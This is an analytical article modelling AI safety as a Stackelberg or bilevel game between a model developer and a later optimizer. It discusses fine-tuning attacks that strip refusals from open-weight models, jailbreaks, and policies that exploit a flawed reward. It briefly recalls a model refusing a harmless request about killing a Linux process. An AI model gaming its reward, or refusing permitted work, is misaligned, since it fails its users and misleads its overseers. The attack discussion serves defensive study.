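# Stackelberg and bilevel models of AI alignment against an optimizer that moves second

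## Background: AI models that others optimize after the developer has finished

A Stackelberg game models two parties who choose one after the other. The leader fixes its choice first, and the follower sees that choice and then does whatever best serves its own ends. In optimization theory, this is a bilevel problem, an optimization problem that has the solution of another as a constraint. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, give the example of a government that wants to reduce pollution from fertilizer. It offers farmers a payment if they keep their use within a certain range. The farmers then decide how much to spread, so the government has to anticipate their decision when it sets the payment.

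In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, this order of moves occurs whenever a developer finishes something and another person or an algorithm then optimizes against it. For example, a company publishes a language model that refuses dangerous requests, and someone else retrains it until it complies. A chatbot user searches for a wording that gets past the refusals. Designers choose a reward that captures only part of what they want, and a training algorithm then raises a model's score on it.

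### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes longer passages by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Large models have billions of weights, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines training as repeatedly adjusting the weights on the basis of examples.

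To adjust the weights, a developer needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, with the learning rate controlling the size of the shift.

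A toy case with a single weight *w* and the loss (*w* − 3)² shows what the learning rate does. The loss is lowest at *w* = 3. Starting from 0, the gradient is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps keep bringing it closer to 3. With a learning rate of 1.1, the weight moves to 6.6, then to −1.32, and each step leaves it farther from 3.

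This procedure works the same way regardless of who runs it or whether the examples are harmful. Anyone with the weights, some text and enough computing power can continue the training and choose the number of steps and the learning rate.

### Fine-tuning, refusal training and prompt attacks

Developers use most of their data, and usually most of their computing power, in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model sees billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar of 2009. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences.

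Fine-tuning is more gradient descent, starting from the existing weights and using a smaller, more specific set of examples. It takes few computing resources because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pre-training. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a technique called low-rank adaptation, which reduces those resources further. The weights of one layer form a large table of numbers. The method freezes this table, adds a correction made by multiplying two thin tables together, and trains only the thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 have about 65,000 in total. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method trained 10,000 times fewer numbers and used a third of the memory that full fine-tuning needs, and the resulting models were about as good as fully fine-tuned ones.

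Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model decline dangerous requests. They train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they reward refusals over compliance. This refusal training changes the model's probabilities so that it is likely to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe, for example. The training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Lambert recalls an early chat model that would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process and instead warned about harming living beings.

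Refusal training has two well-known weaknesses, which *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) discusses together. In a prompt attack, or jailbreak, the attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for an input that makes the model produce harmful content. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. This requires access to the weights, or at least to a service through which a company lets customers fine-tune its model.

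A model's refusals break down after a handful of steps of harmful fine-tuning, according to Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several similar results. In one, Lermen and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing. In another, roughly a hundred examples were enough to undo safety training. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a customer may remove some of the protection unintentionally.

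### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some of what developers want is hard to put into examples. People can usually tell which of two answers is more helpful or more tactful, but few could write down the rule they use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgments into a training signal. Lambert describes it in three steps.

The developer first fine-tunes a base model to follow instructions. People then compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a single numerical score. Finally, the first model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained at this stage is called the policy, the general term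 in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are pieces of text.

The reward model only approximates human judgment, so its score is a proxy reward. When training pushes hard on a proxy, the score tends to keep rising while the real quality of the answers rises for a time and then falls. Lambert calls this over-optimization. Some policies drift towards long, confident, unhelpful answers, and others repeat rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly. Over-optimization differs from memorizing training examples because the policy does get better at earning the reward, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality.

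Developers restrain the process by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, a copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning stage. This distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities for text, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. A heavy KL penalty keeps the policy close to where it started but slows progress, while a light one allows the policy to produce text that the reward model scores wrongly. Lambert does not expect any setting to remove the problem, since the reward is itself a learned model.

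For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a test of whether the final answer is correct. This removes the reward model's errors, but a policy can still learn to exploit a badly designed check.

### A developer publishes, and a stranger retrains

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has released for anyone to download. The developer cannot undo the release, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an April 2025 update of GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version, which was possible because the model ran on its own servers. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Some people who download open-weight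 models want them without the refusals, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that have been fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

In this story the company is the leader because it chooses first, and the stranger is the follower because they react to that choice. Each has a payoff, which measures how well the outcome serves that player. A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other has already done.

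In an example with invented numbers, the company has two versions of its model ready and must publish one. The stranger has two sets of harmful examples and can train the model only once. The stranger's payoff is the share of harmful requests that the model answers after this training, and the company wants that share to be low.

| Published version | Harmful requests answered at release | After training on set 1 | After training on set 2 |
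|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 95% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 40% |

A company that thinks one move ahead publishes version B, although version A looks better on the only figure that a test before release would show. The stranger's best response to A is the first set, which leaves a model that answers 95% of harmful requests, whereas the best response to B is the second set, which leaves 40%. The company cares about post-attack harm, which is how harmful the model is once the follower has responded. If it tries out B with the first set alone, it will expect B to answer 20% of harmful requests after the attack, but the actual figure will be 40%.

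The figures in the table also apply only to a stranger limited to a single training run. That limit is the stranger's response budget, the most a follower may use in responding. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work laborious.

A user who searches for prompts is also a follower. The weights stay on the company's servers, so the user sends the model queries instead of training it as the stranger did. The harm lies in the answers the user extracts, not in an altered model. The roles are also less stable, because a company that watches its traffic can change the model in response and become the follower itself.

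The third case has no attacker. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the designer in RLHF as the leader, who chooses a reward model and the strength of the KL penalty, and the optimizer that trains the policy as the follower. On this reading, reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in ways the designer did not want, is a good response to a badly chosen reward rather than a malfunction. Gradient descent can produce this response without any knowledge of what the designer meant.

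### From market leaders to model weights

The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 analysed a market with two firms. One firm commits to a quantity of goods, and the other takes that quantity as given and picks its own. Because the first firm can anticipate the second firm's response, it does better than it would if both chose at the same time. Mathematicians developed the nested form separately. Bracken and McGill wrote in 1973 about optimization problems whose constraints include other optimization problems, and Candler and Norton named bilevel programming later that decade.

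Machine learning researchers took up the idea because of spam. A spam filter works less well once senders adapt to it. In "Adversarial Classification" (2004), Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game between filter and spammer. Brückner and Scheffer made it an explicit Stackelberg game in 2011, with the filter's designer as leader. The spammer in these models changes only the filter's input, as a prompt attacker changes only a language model's input.

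Henderson and colleagues considered a follower who changes the model itself. In the August 2023 revision of their paper, they pointed to Meta's Llama, whose weights had leaked despite restricted access, and argued that developers should plan for when an adversary has the weights. They proposed a "self-destructing" model, which the developer trains against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it, so that adapting the finished model to a harmful task is no easier for a real attacker than starting from scratch. In a small demonstration with BERT-tiny, a very small language model, they preserved the ability to identify a person's profession from a short biography while blocking fine-tuning to identify the person's gender. The blocked model did about as badly at the gender task as a network with random weights. They also warned against over-confidence and expected attackers to find ways around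 some of these defences.

Tamirisa and colleagues extended the approach to large language models in 2024 and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, where ordinary refusals had lasted for a handful. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) found that continued fine-tuning wore down every defence it tested, on four models. The two findings are compatible, because a defence may hold against the attack its developer simulated and fail against a longer one. A developer who solves the game on paper, or trains a model against an approximation of it, learns how one follower responds under one budget. This leaves open when solving such a game shows that the model is safe.

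## Stackelberg, Nash and minimax solutions compared, and the argument from a solved game to a safe model

Game theory has several ways to solve a two-player game, and they can give different answers for the same payoffs. To conclude from a solved game that its model is safe, a developer has to know which solution it computed and what that solution assumes about the person who will optimize against the model.

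### The game in symbols

Let *x* be the leader's choice from the set *X* of available choices, for example the version of a model that a company publishes. Let *y* be the follower's response, for example a training run, and let *Y* be the set of all responses within the follower's response budget. The leader's payoff is *u*(*x*, *y*) and the follower's is *v*(*x*, *y*).

Once the leader has chosen *x*, the follower looks for the response with the highest *v*. Its set of best responses, BR(*x*), contains every *y* in *Y* such that *v*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *v*(*x*, *y*′) for all *y*′ in *Y*. BR(*x*) may contain several tied responses.

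In a Nash equilibrium, *y* is a best response to *x*, and *x* gives the leader its highest payoff against that *y*. A Stackelberg leader instead works out how the follower would respond to each *x*, and picks the *x* that gives the leader its highest payoff once the follower has responded. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, call this the "best response to the best response". They study one leader with several followers, such as a government that sets a tax rate for many companies. The followers' joint response is then a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

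The bilevel form uses costs instead of payoffs. The leader minimizes *F*(*x*, *y*) over *x* in *X*, subject to *y* minimizing *f*(*x*, *y*′) over all *y*′ in *Y*. With *F* = −*u* and *f* = −*v*, this is the Stackelberg problem. The leader's minimization is the outer problem and the follower's is the inner one.

*Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a short version of Stackelberg's two-firm market. The firms produce *x* and *y* units of the same good, which sells at a price of 1 − *x* − *y*, so the first firm earns *x*(1 − *x* − *y*). The second firm does best with *y* = (1 − *x*)/2. Substituting this into the first firm's profit gives *x*(1 − *x*)/2, which is highest at *x* = 1/2. The second firm then produces 1/4, and the first earns 1/8. If both chose at the same time, each would produce 1/3 and earn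 1/9.

The leader gains by accounting for how the follower's output changes with its own. At the Stackelberg solution, a small increase in *x* would lower the first firm's profit at a rate of 1/4 if the second firm did not react. But the second firm cuts its output by half the increase, which raises the first firm's profit at the same rate. The derivative that includes both effects, called the hypergradient, is therefore zero, as expected at a maximum. The hypergradient exists only where the follower has a single best response that changes smoothly with *x*.

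### A model release with three different answers

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a small abstract game to show the value of commitment. The same payoffs can describe a model release. The developer publishes either its full model (U) or a hardened one (D), which is less capable but resists tampering. The user either strips the safeguards (L) or builds a product on the model as it is (R). Each cell gives the developer's payoff first and the user's second.

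| | L: user strips the safeguards | R: user builds on the model as it is |
|---|---|---|
| U: full model | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D: hardened model | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that the developer and the user choose at the same time. The full model earns the developer one unit more than the hardened model whatever the user does, so the developer publishes the full model (U). The user expects this and strips the safeguards. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore UL, which gives the developer a payoff of 1.

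If the developer can commit to the hardened model before the user acts, the user does better by building on it, and the developer gets 2. If the developer only announced the hardened model, the user would ignore the announcement and prepare to strip the safeguards, because the developer would still gain by switching to U at the last moment.

A developer who can commit to a random choice does better still. Let *p* be the probability of publishing the full model. The user then expects *p* from stripping and 1 − *p* from building, and so prefers to build when *p* is below one half. If the user builds, the developer expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, which is 2.49 at *p* = 0.49. At *p* = 0.5 the user is indifferent, and the developer expects 2.5 if the user builds.

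This works only if the user knows the probabilities but acts before learning which model was drawn. A user who can inspect the published model first will strip U and build on D, and a 50:50 draw then gives the developer only 1.5 on average. The result therefore has limited use for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can examine them before deciding what to do, and the relevant figure for such a release is 2.

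Conitzer also explains why optimal commitment never leaves a leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor or the leader can break them with a small adjustment. The leader can always commit to its own part of the Nash equilibrium, and the follower's part is then still a best response. In the release game, only the developer gains from commitment. The user gets 1 both at the Nash equilibrium and when the developer commits to the hardened model, but expects only 0.51 if the developer commits to publishing the full model with probability 0.49.

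### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a zero-sum game, *u* + *v* = 0 for every pair of choices, so whatever one player gains the other loses. The earlier example with versions A and B was zero-sum, because the stranger wanted the model to answer as many harmful requests as possible and the company wanted the opposite. A general-sum game allows any payoffs. The release game is general-sum, because the developer and the user both prefer DR to DL.

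The maximin value is the highest payoff the leader can guarantee if the follower does whatever is worst for it, which is the maximum over *x* of the minimum over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*). The minimax value is the minimum over *y* of the maximum over *x*, the lowest payoff to which the follower can hold a leader who responds to it. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that the two values are equal in every finite zero-sum game if the players may randomize.

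In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response is the worst one for the leader, so a Stackelberg leader solves the maximin problem. A Nash equilibrium gives each player the same value, so the solutions coincide and moving first neither helps nor hurts. The leader may need to randomize, however. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to paper, but one who commits to playing each move with probability one third loses nothing by announcing those probabilities.

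A trained network is more like a commitment to rock, because its weights have definite values, and averaging the weights of two networks does not produce a network that behaves like a random choice between them. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) studies a game in which a designer chooses the weights of an image classifier with a given structure. An adversary then shifts each image by at most a set distance, the attack radius, to cause as much error as possible. Gao and colleagues say that Nash equilibria do not exist in this setting, but they prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium with the designer as leader does if the weights are bounded and the loss is continuous.

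Their result also gives a game-theoretic interpretation of adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a network on the worst alterations it can find. If a developer could carry out that training exactly, with a suitable loss, the resulting network would classify at least as many images correctly throughout the attack radius as any other network of the same structure. The guarantee does not cover larger alterations.

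### Ties

The bilevel problem is incomplete when the follower may have several best responses. Pujara and Sinha write the leader's "min" in quotation marks for this reason. An optimistic leader assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so it maximizes the largest *u*(*x*, *y*) over all *y* in BR(*x*), while a pessimistic leader maximizes the smallest.

In the release game, the two assumptions give different results at *p* = 1/2, where the user is indifferent. The developer gets 2.5 if the user builds and 0.5 if the user strips the safeguards. A pessimistic developer therefore stays just below one half. It gets 2.49 at *p* = 0.49 and 2.499 at *p* = 0.499. It can always gain by moving closer to one half but never reaches 2.5, so strictly speaking, the pessimistic version of this game has no equilibrium.

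Ties of this kind are common. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, consider finite games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader's best optimistic commitment either involves no randomization or is unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The reason is probably the same as in the release game, where the leader raises *p* until any further increase would change the follower's response, and at that point the follower is indifferent.

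An older theorem by von Stengel and Zamir makes this less alarming. In almost all finite games, a pessimistic leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value by changing its strategy slightly to break the tie. But the leader must be able to make small adjustments, and a company that must publish one of two finished versions cannot.

The step back also has to be large enough to allow for a follower who makes mistakes. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) let the leader plan for the worst of all responses that give the follower a payoff less than δ below its best. In the release game, the developer must then make the follower's payoff from building at least δ higher than its payoff from stripping, which means 1 − 2*p* ≥ δ. The best choice is *p* = (1 − δ)/2, and the developer gets 2.5 − δ/2. For δ = 0.2, it publishes the full model with probability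 0.4 and gets 2.4.

Once δ exceeds 1, no choice of *p* reliably deters such a user. The developer can then guarantee only the maximin value of 1, by publishing the full model. Gan and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimistic value is at least as high as the robust value, which is at least as high as the maximin value.

### Why the optimistic version is easier to solve

For finite games, Conitzer describes a method that solves one linear program for each possible response. A linear program maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints, and computers can solve even large ones quickly. Each program finds the leader's best random choice among those that make the given response optimal for the follower. In the release game, stripping is a best response when *p* ≥ 1/2, so the developer's payoff *p* is at most 1. Building is a best response when *p* ≤ 1/2, so the payoff 2 + *p*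 is at most 2.5. The method returns the larger value, 2.5, which the developer gets at *p* = 1/2.

This calculation assumes that the tie at *p* = 1/2 breaks in the developer's favour. A pessimistic calculation would require *p* < 1/2, and then no maximum exists.

A similar difference appears when the choices are continuous. An optimistic leader in effect also chooses *y* from BR(*x*). If the inner problem is convex (roughly, every local optimum is a global one), the leader can replace it with the conditions for a best response and solve an ordinary optimization problem. A pessimistic leader has to find, for every *x*, which of the follower's best responses is worst for the leader. Pujara and Sinha describe this as effectively a three-level task.

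They also state a stronger condition for a pessimistic solution to exist. Roughly, a best response to *x* must not suddenly disappear when *x* changes slightly. The release game violates this condition, because stripping is a best response at *p* = 0.5 but not at 0.499.

The added difficulty of the pessimistic version depends on the problem. Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025), in *On Coupling Constraints in Pessimistic Linear Bilevel Optimization*, show that any pessimistic linear problem with one follower can be rewritten as an optimistic one with the same best choices for the leader. This rewriting does not work in general with several followers. Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, prove that the pessimistic linear problem then belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be strictly harder.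 Outside the linear case, *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) reports that a pessimistic problem can remain intractable even when the optimistic solution is known.

Convenience is a poor reason to assume that an attacker will break ties in the leader's favour. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, consider this assumption reasonable when there is only one follower, since an indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing what the leader prefers. A customer who values the relationship may behave this way, but someone trying to remove a model's safeguards would not.

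When an attacker wants harm for its own sake, the game is zero-sum, and ties between the attacker's best responses make no difference because all of them are equally bad for the defender. Ties matter when the attacker has a different goal. Suppose a fraudster needs a model that writes convincing phishing emails, and two fine-tuning runs would work equally well, but one would also make the model answer questions about biological weapons. The fraudster does not care which run to use, so the defender should plan for the more harmful one.

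### Five premises for a safety claim

Let *h*(*x*, *y*) be the post-attack harm when the developer has published *x* and the follower has responded with *y*. The developer computes the follower's best response to its model and measures the harm that results. For this figure to limit the harm in the real world, five premises have to hold:

1. Commitment: the developer's choice stays fixed, and the follower sees it before acting.
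2. Response set: the follower's options and budget are those in the model of the game.
3. Payoffs: the follower ranks its options as the model of the game assumes.
4. Best response: the response that the developer computed is close to the follower's best one.
5. Ties: if the follower has several best responses, the developer counts the most harmful.

The conclusion is that post-attack harm is at most the computed value, plus whatever error the fourth premise allows. Under the first three premises, the real follower faces the same problem as the follower in the calculation, so its best responses are the same. Under the last two, the developer has found the most harmful of these responses or come close.

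Version B from the earlier example shows why each premise is necessary. The stranger can train B once. B answers 20% of harmful requests after training on the first set of harmful examples, or 40% after training on the second. When all five premises hold, the company correctly computes a limit of 40%. In each row below, one premise fails and the other four hold.

| Premise that fails | What happens | Computed limit | Actual harm |
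|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The company later publishes version A as well, and the stranger trains that one. | 40% | 95% |
| Response set | The stranger has a third set of examples, which the company did not consider. | 40% | 70% |
| Payoffs | The company assumes that the stranger wants the cheaper run, on set 1, but the stranger wants the most harm. | 20% | 40% |
| Best response | The company tests set 2 with a bad learning rate, sees only 15%, and takes set 1 for the worst attack. | 20% | 40% |
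| Ties | The stranger needs one answer that either set unlocks. The company counts on set 1, and the stranger uses set 2. | 20% | 40% |

A commitment must also be visible, which the release game illustrates better. If the developer publishes the hardened model but the user believes it is the full one, the user strips the safeguards and the developer gets 0 instead of 2. How far real developers can make their choices fixed and visible depends on whether they publish the weights or keep them on their own servers.

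A defender does not need the premises about payoffs and ties if it takes the largest *h*(*x*, *y*) over the whole response set *Y*. No follower who stays within *Y* can exceed that maximum, whatever it wants and however badly it plays. But this limit is looser, and relying on it sometimes leads to a worse choice. In the release game, a developer that reasons this way expects 0 from the hardened model and 1 from the full one, so it publishes the full model, although a user who follows their own interest would have left the hardened one alone.

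A defender who relies on the follower's payoffs must also assume that the follower pursues them competently. A follower's mistake can only reduce the harm in a zero-sum game, but it may increase the harm in a general-sum game, as when a user strips the safeguards from the hardened model for no gain.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check, because an incomplete search can only underestimate the worst-case harm. The worst attack a developer has found gives a lower bound on that harm, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. If the game is zero-sum and the developer can prove that its attack is within five percentage points of the best one, it can get an upper bound by adding five points to the harm it measured. Such a proof is hard to produce for a fine-tuning attacker, whose best response is the outcome of a long training run with many possible settings.

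In a general-sum game, even a nearly perfect solution of the inner problem may be insufficient. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the follower has exactly one best response to every choice of the leader. The follower's preference for that response depends on a positive number so small that a solver may treat it as zero, which makes the follower wrongly appear indifferent between responses.

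With a tolerance of one part in a hundred million, a follower's problem with eight variables is enough to cause this error. If the leader's two variables can range from 1 to 100, the leader's true optimum is 99. An optimistic solver reports 200 with both variables set to 100, but that choice gives the leader 0. A pessimistic solver reports −2, which is also off by 101 but doesn't overstate what the leader will get.

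None of the five premises requires the leader's own choice to be optimal. The argument applies to whatever model the developer has published, so the 95% limit that the company would compute for version A is as valid as the 40% limit for version B. To find the best defence, a developer must solve the outer problem over all the weights that a network could have. A developer that fails at this can still know how harmful its model can become, as long as it has solved the inner problem for that model. An optimal choice may also be unsafe. The classifier in the equilibrium of Gao and colleagues is the most robust network with its structure, but an adversary may still fool it on many images if every other network with that structure does worse.

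## Whether the defender's choice is fixed and visible: released weights, hosted models and repeated play

The first of the five premises, commitment, requires the developer's choice to stay fixed and the follower to see it before acting. A company that publishes a model's weights meets both conditions, since it cannot take the file back and anyone can inspect it, but this also makes its choice easier to attack. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can replace the model at any time, and users can learn about the model only by sending it queries. The Stackelberg game therefore seems to fit published models better than hosted ones, although a hosted service can commit in ways that a publisher cannot.

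### Two versions and two attacks

Suppose a developer has trained two versions of a model and hardened each against a different attack. Each attack succeeds with probability 0.1 against the version hardened against it and 0.9 against the other. If the developer publishes either version, the attacker can inspect it and use the attack it was not hardened against, which succeeds with probability 0.9. As in the release game, choosing the version by coin toss does not help, because the attacker can see which one was published.

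A hosted service can hide which version handles each request. If it picks one of the two versions at random for each request, with equal probability, either attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. This holds even if the attacker knows how the service chooses, because that knowledge does not favour either attack.

This protection weakens quickly if the attacker can try again. If the defender draws a new version for each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999. Drawing a version once and keeping it would be worse for the defender. The attacker could then try each attack once and succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91, compared with 0.75 for two attempts against fresh draws.

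An attacker needs two attempts on average against fresh draws and 1.1 against published weights, so keeping the draw secret adds less than one attempt. Secrecy helps the defender more when attempts are limited. If a service closes an account after one failed attack and can stop the same person from opening another, the attacker's overall probability of success stays at 0.5.

### When the leader wants to be seen

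In the release game, the developer gained because the user could see that it had released the hardened model. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that when a player commits first, their equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as their payoffs from any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of choices and tells each player only their own part, and neither gains by disobeying.

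This result assumes that the leader can mix its choices in any proportion, but a published file is a single choice. In the example with two versions, the attacker succeeds half the time if both sides choose at random and simultaneously, but 90% of the time against a published version, so the developer does worse by committing to one.

The outcome of the release game also depends on the user seeing without error which version the developer released. Suppose the user tests the model before deciding, and the test identifies the version correctly 99 times out of 100. A user who is certain that the developer released the hardened model will dismiss any contrary result as an error and build on the model anyway. But then the developer can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by releasing the full model. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium left is the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game,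 where the developer's payoff is 1.

The economist Bagwell made this argument in 1995 and concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. They are the payoffs of the release game with constants added, which do not affect what either player prefers to do.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. The noisy release game also has an equilibrium in which the developer releases the hardened model with probability 0.99. When the test result is "full", the user considers both versions equally likely, because the developer rarely releases the full model and the test is rarely wrong. The user then builds with probability 0.49, and always builds when the result is "hardened".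 The developer's expected payoff is 1.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy finds an equilibrium of this kind whenever the test is right at least 75% of the time. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that almost all games with small noise have an equilibrium outcome close to at least one of the original ones.

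Theory does not settle which equilibrium people will play, so Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a game with the same structure for small cash payments. Leaders wrote their choice inside an envelope. Followers saw a label on the outside, which was wrong 1% of the time in one group and 10% in another. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose the Stackelberg move in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session 9 of 11 leaders eventually chose it. Most followers trusted the label, and the leaders learned to rely on this. The experiment is reassuring about small errors of observation, but a customer judging how well a model resists tampering has a harder task than a student reading a label.

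Evaluating a model also costs money. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that, in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's move, both players get the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not observe it. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. A developer who hopes that visible safeguards will deter misuse should therefore make them cheap to check.

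Deterrence matters only for followers who have an alternative they would prefer to attacking. An attacker who wants harm for its own sake will attack whichever model the developer offers, and gains from seeing more of the developer's choice. A limit on harm computed for an attacker who sees everything also holds for one who sees less. In a zero-sum game, a safety claim therefore requires the developer's choice to stay fixed, but the attacker need not see it.

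### Published weights and hosted models

Published weights do not change, but the resources and methods of the people who attack them do. If the price of computing halved every two years, for example, the sum that pays for 1,000 training steps today would pay for 32,000 in ten years. A developer who states the attacker's response budget in dollars is therefore making a claim that weakens with time. A budget stated in training steps avoids this problem, but more people can afford to exceed it every year. Attackers may also learn methods unknown at release, so their response set can grow along with their budget.

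The developer cannot repair the damage by publishing a better version, because copies of the old one remain and an attacker will choose the least protected version that still serves the purpose. After several releases, the limit on post-attack harm is therefore the highest of the limits for the individual versions. A safer successor protects the people who choose to use it, but it does not lower that maximum. The developer also does not see most of the attacks, because they take place on other people's machines.

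A company that hosts its model can see the queries. When it learns from an incident that a prompt gets past the refusals, it can patch the model for everyone at once. It can also withdraw a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But any safety claim about a hosted model applies only to the version that the company tested. In the example with two versions, replacing one with the other blocks the current attack but lets the other attack through.

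The company can still commit to something less specific than a set of weights. For instance, it might promise never to serve a model whose safeguards fall below a stated level, while remaining free to change everything else. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders who can commit only to a set of actions and choose within it later. If these sets divide the leader's options into intervals, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and with none. A safety claim based on such a promise must hold for the worst model the promise allows.

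### Why the slower player leads

A provider that patches its model and an attacker who looks for new prompts keep adjusting to each other, so it is unclear who moves first. The same question arises in strategic classification, where people alter their data to get a better result from a model, as when loan applicants take out extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier work assumed that the model's owner leads and that everyone else responds immediately. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that who leads depends on how often each side updates.

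Zrnic and colleagues use a spam filter to illustrate how the slower side becomes the leader, because the faster side has time to settle on its best response between the slower side's moves. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, and the designer should choose the filter with this in mind. If the designer retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, each new batch soon meets a filter that has adapted to it, so a sensible spammer considers how the filter will react. Zrnic and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions, including a large enough gap in speed, play approaches the corresponding Stackelberg equilibrium on average.

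Speed can matter a lot in the example with two versions. Suppose the provider runs one version at a time and switches every week, and the attacker needs a day to change to the right attack. The attack succeeds with probability 0.1 on the first day and 0.9 on the other six, an average of 0.79. If instead the attacker changes attacks every week and the provider needs a day to switch versions, the attack succeeds with probability 0.9 on the first day and 0.1 on the other six, an average of 0.21.

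| Situation | Average success of one attempt |
|---|---|
| Published weights | 0.90 |
| Provider switches weekly, attacker adapts in a day | 0.79 |
| Provider secretly draws a version for each request | 0.50 |
| Attacker switches weekly, provider adapts in a day | 0.21 |

Zrnic and colleagues point out that following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game, and is strictly better when no Nash equilibrium exists. This game has no Nash equilibrium as long as each side uses a single version or attack at a time. An attacker can avoid the result in the last row of the table by choosing an attack at random for each attempt, which brings the average back to 0.5.

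How much the provider should rely on patching quickly depends on the kind of harm. In the last row, the attack still succeeds nine times out of ten on the first day. A patch within a day prevents most of the harm from a steady stream of phishing emails, but it comes too late if the attacker needs only one set of instructions for a weapon.

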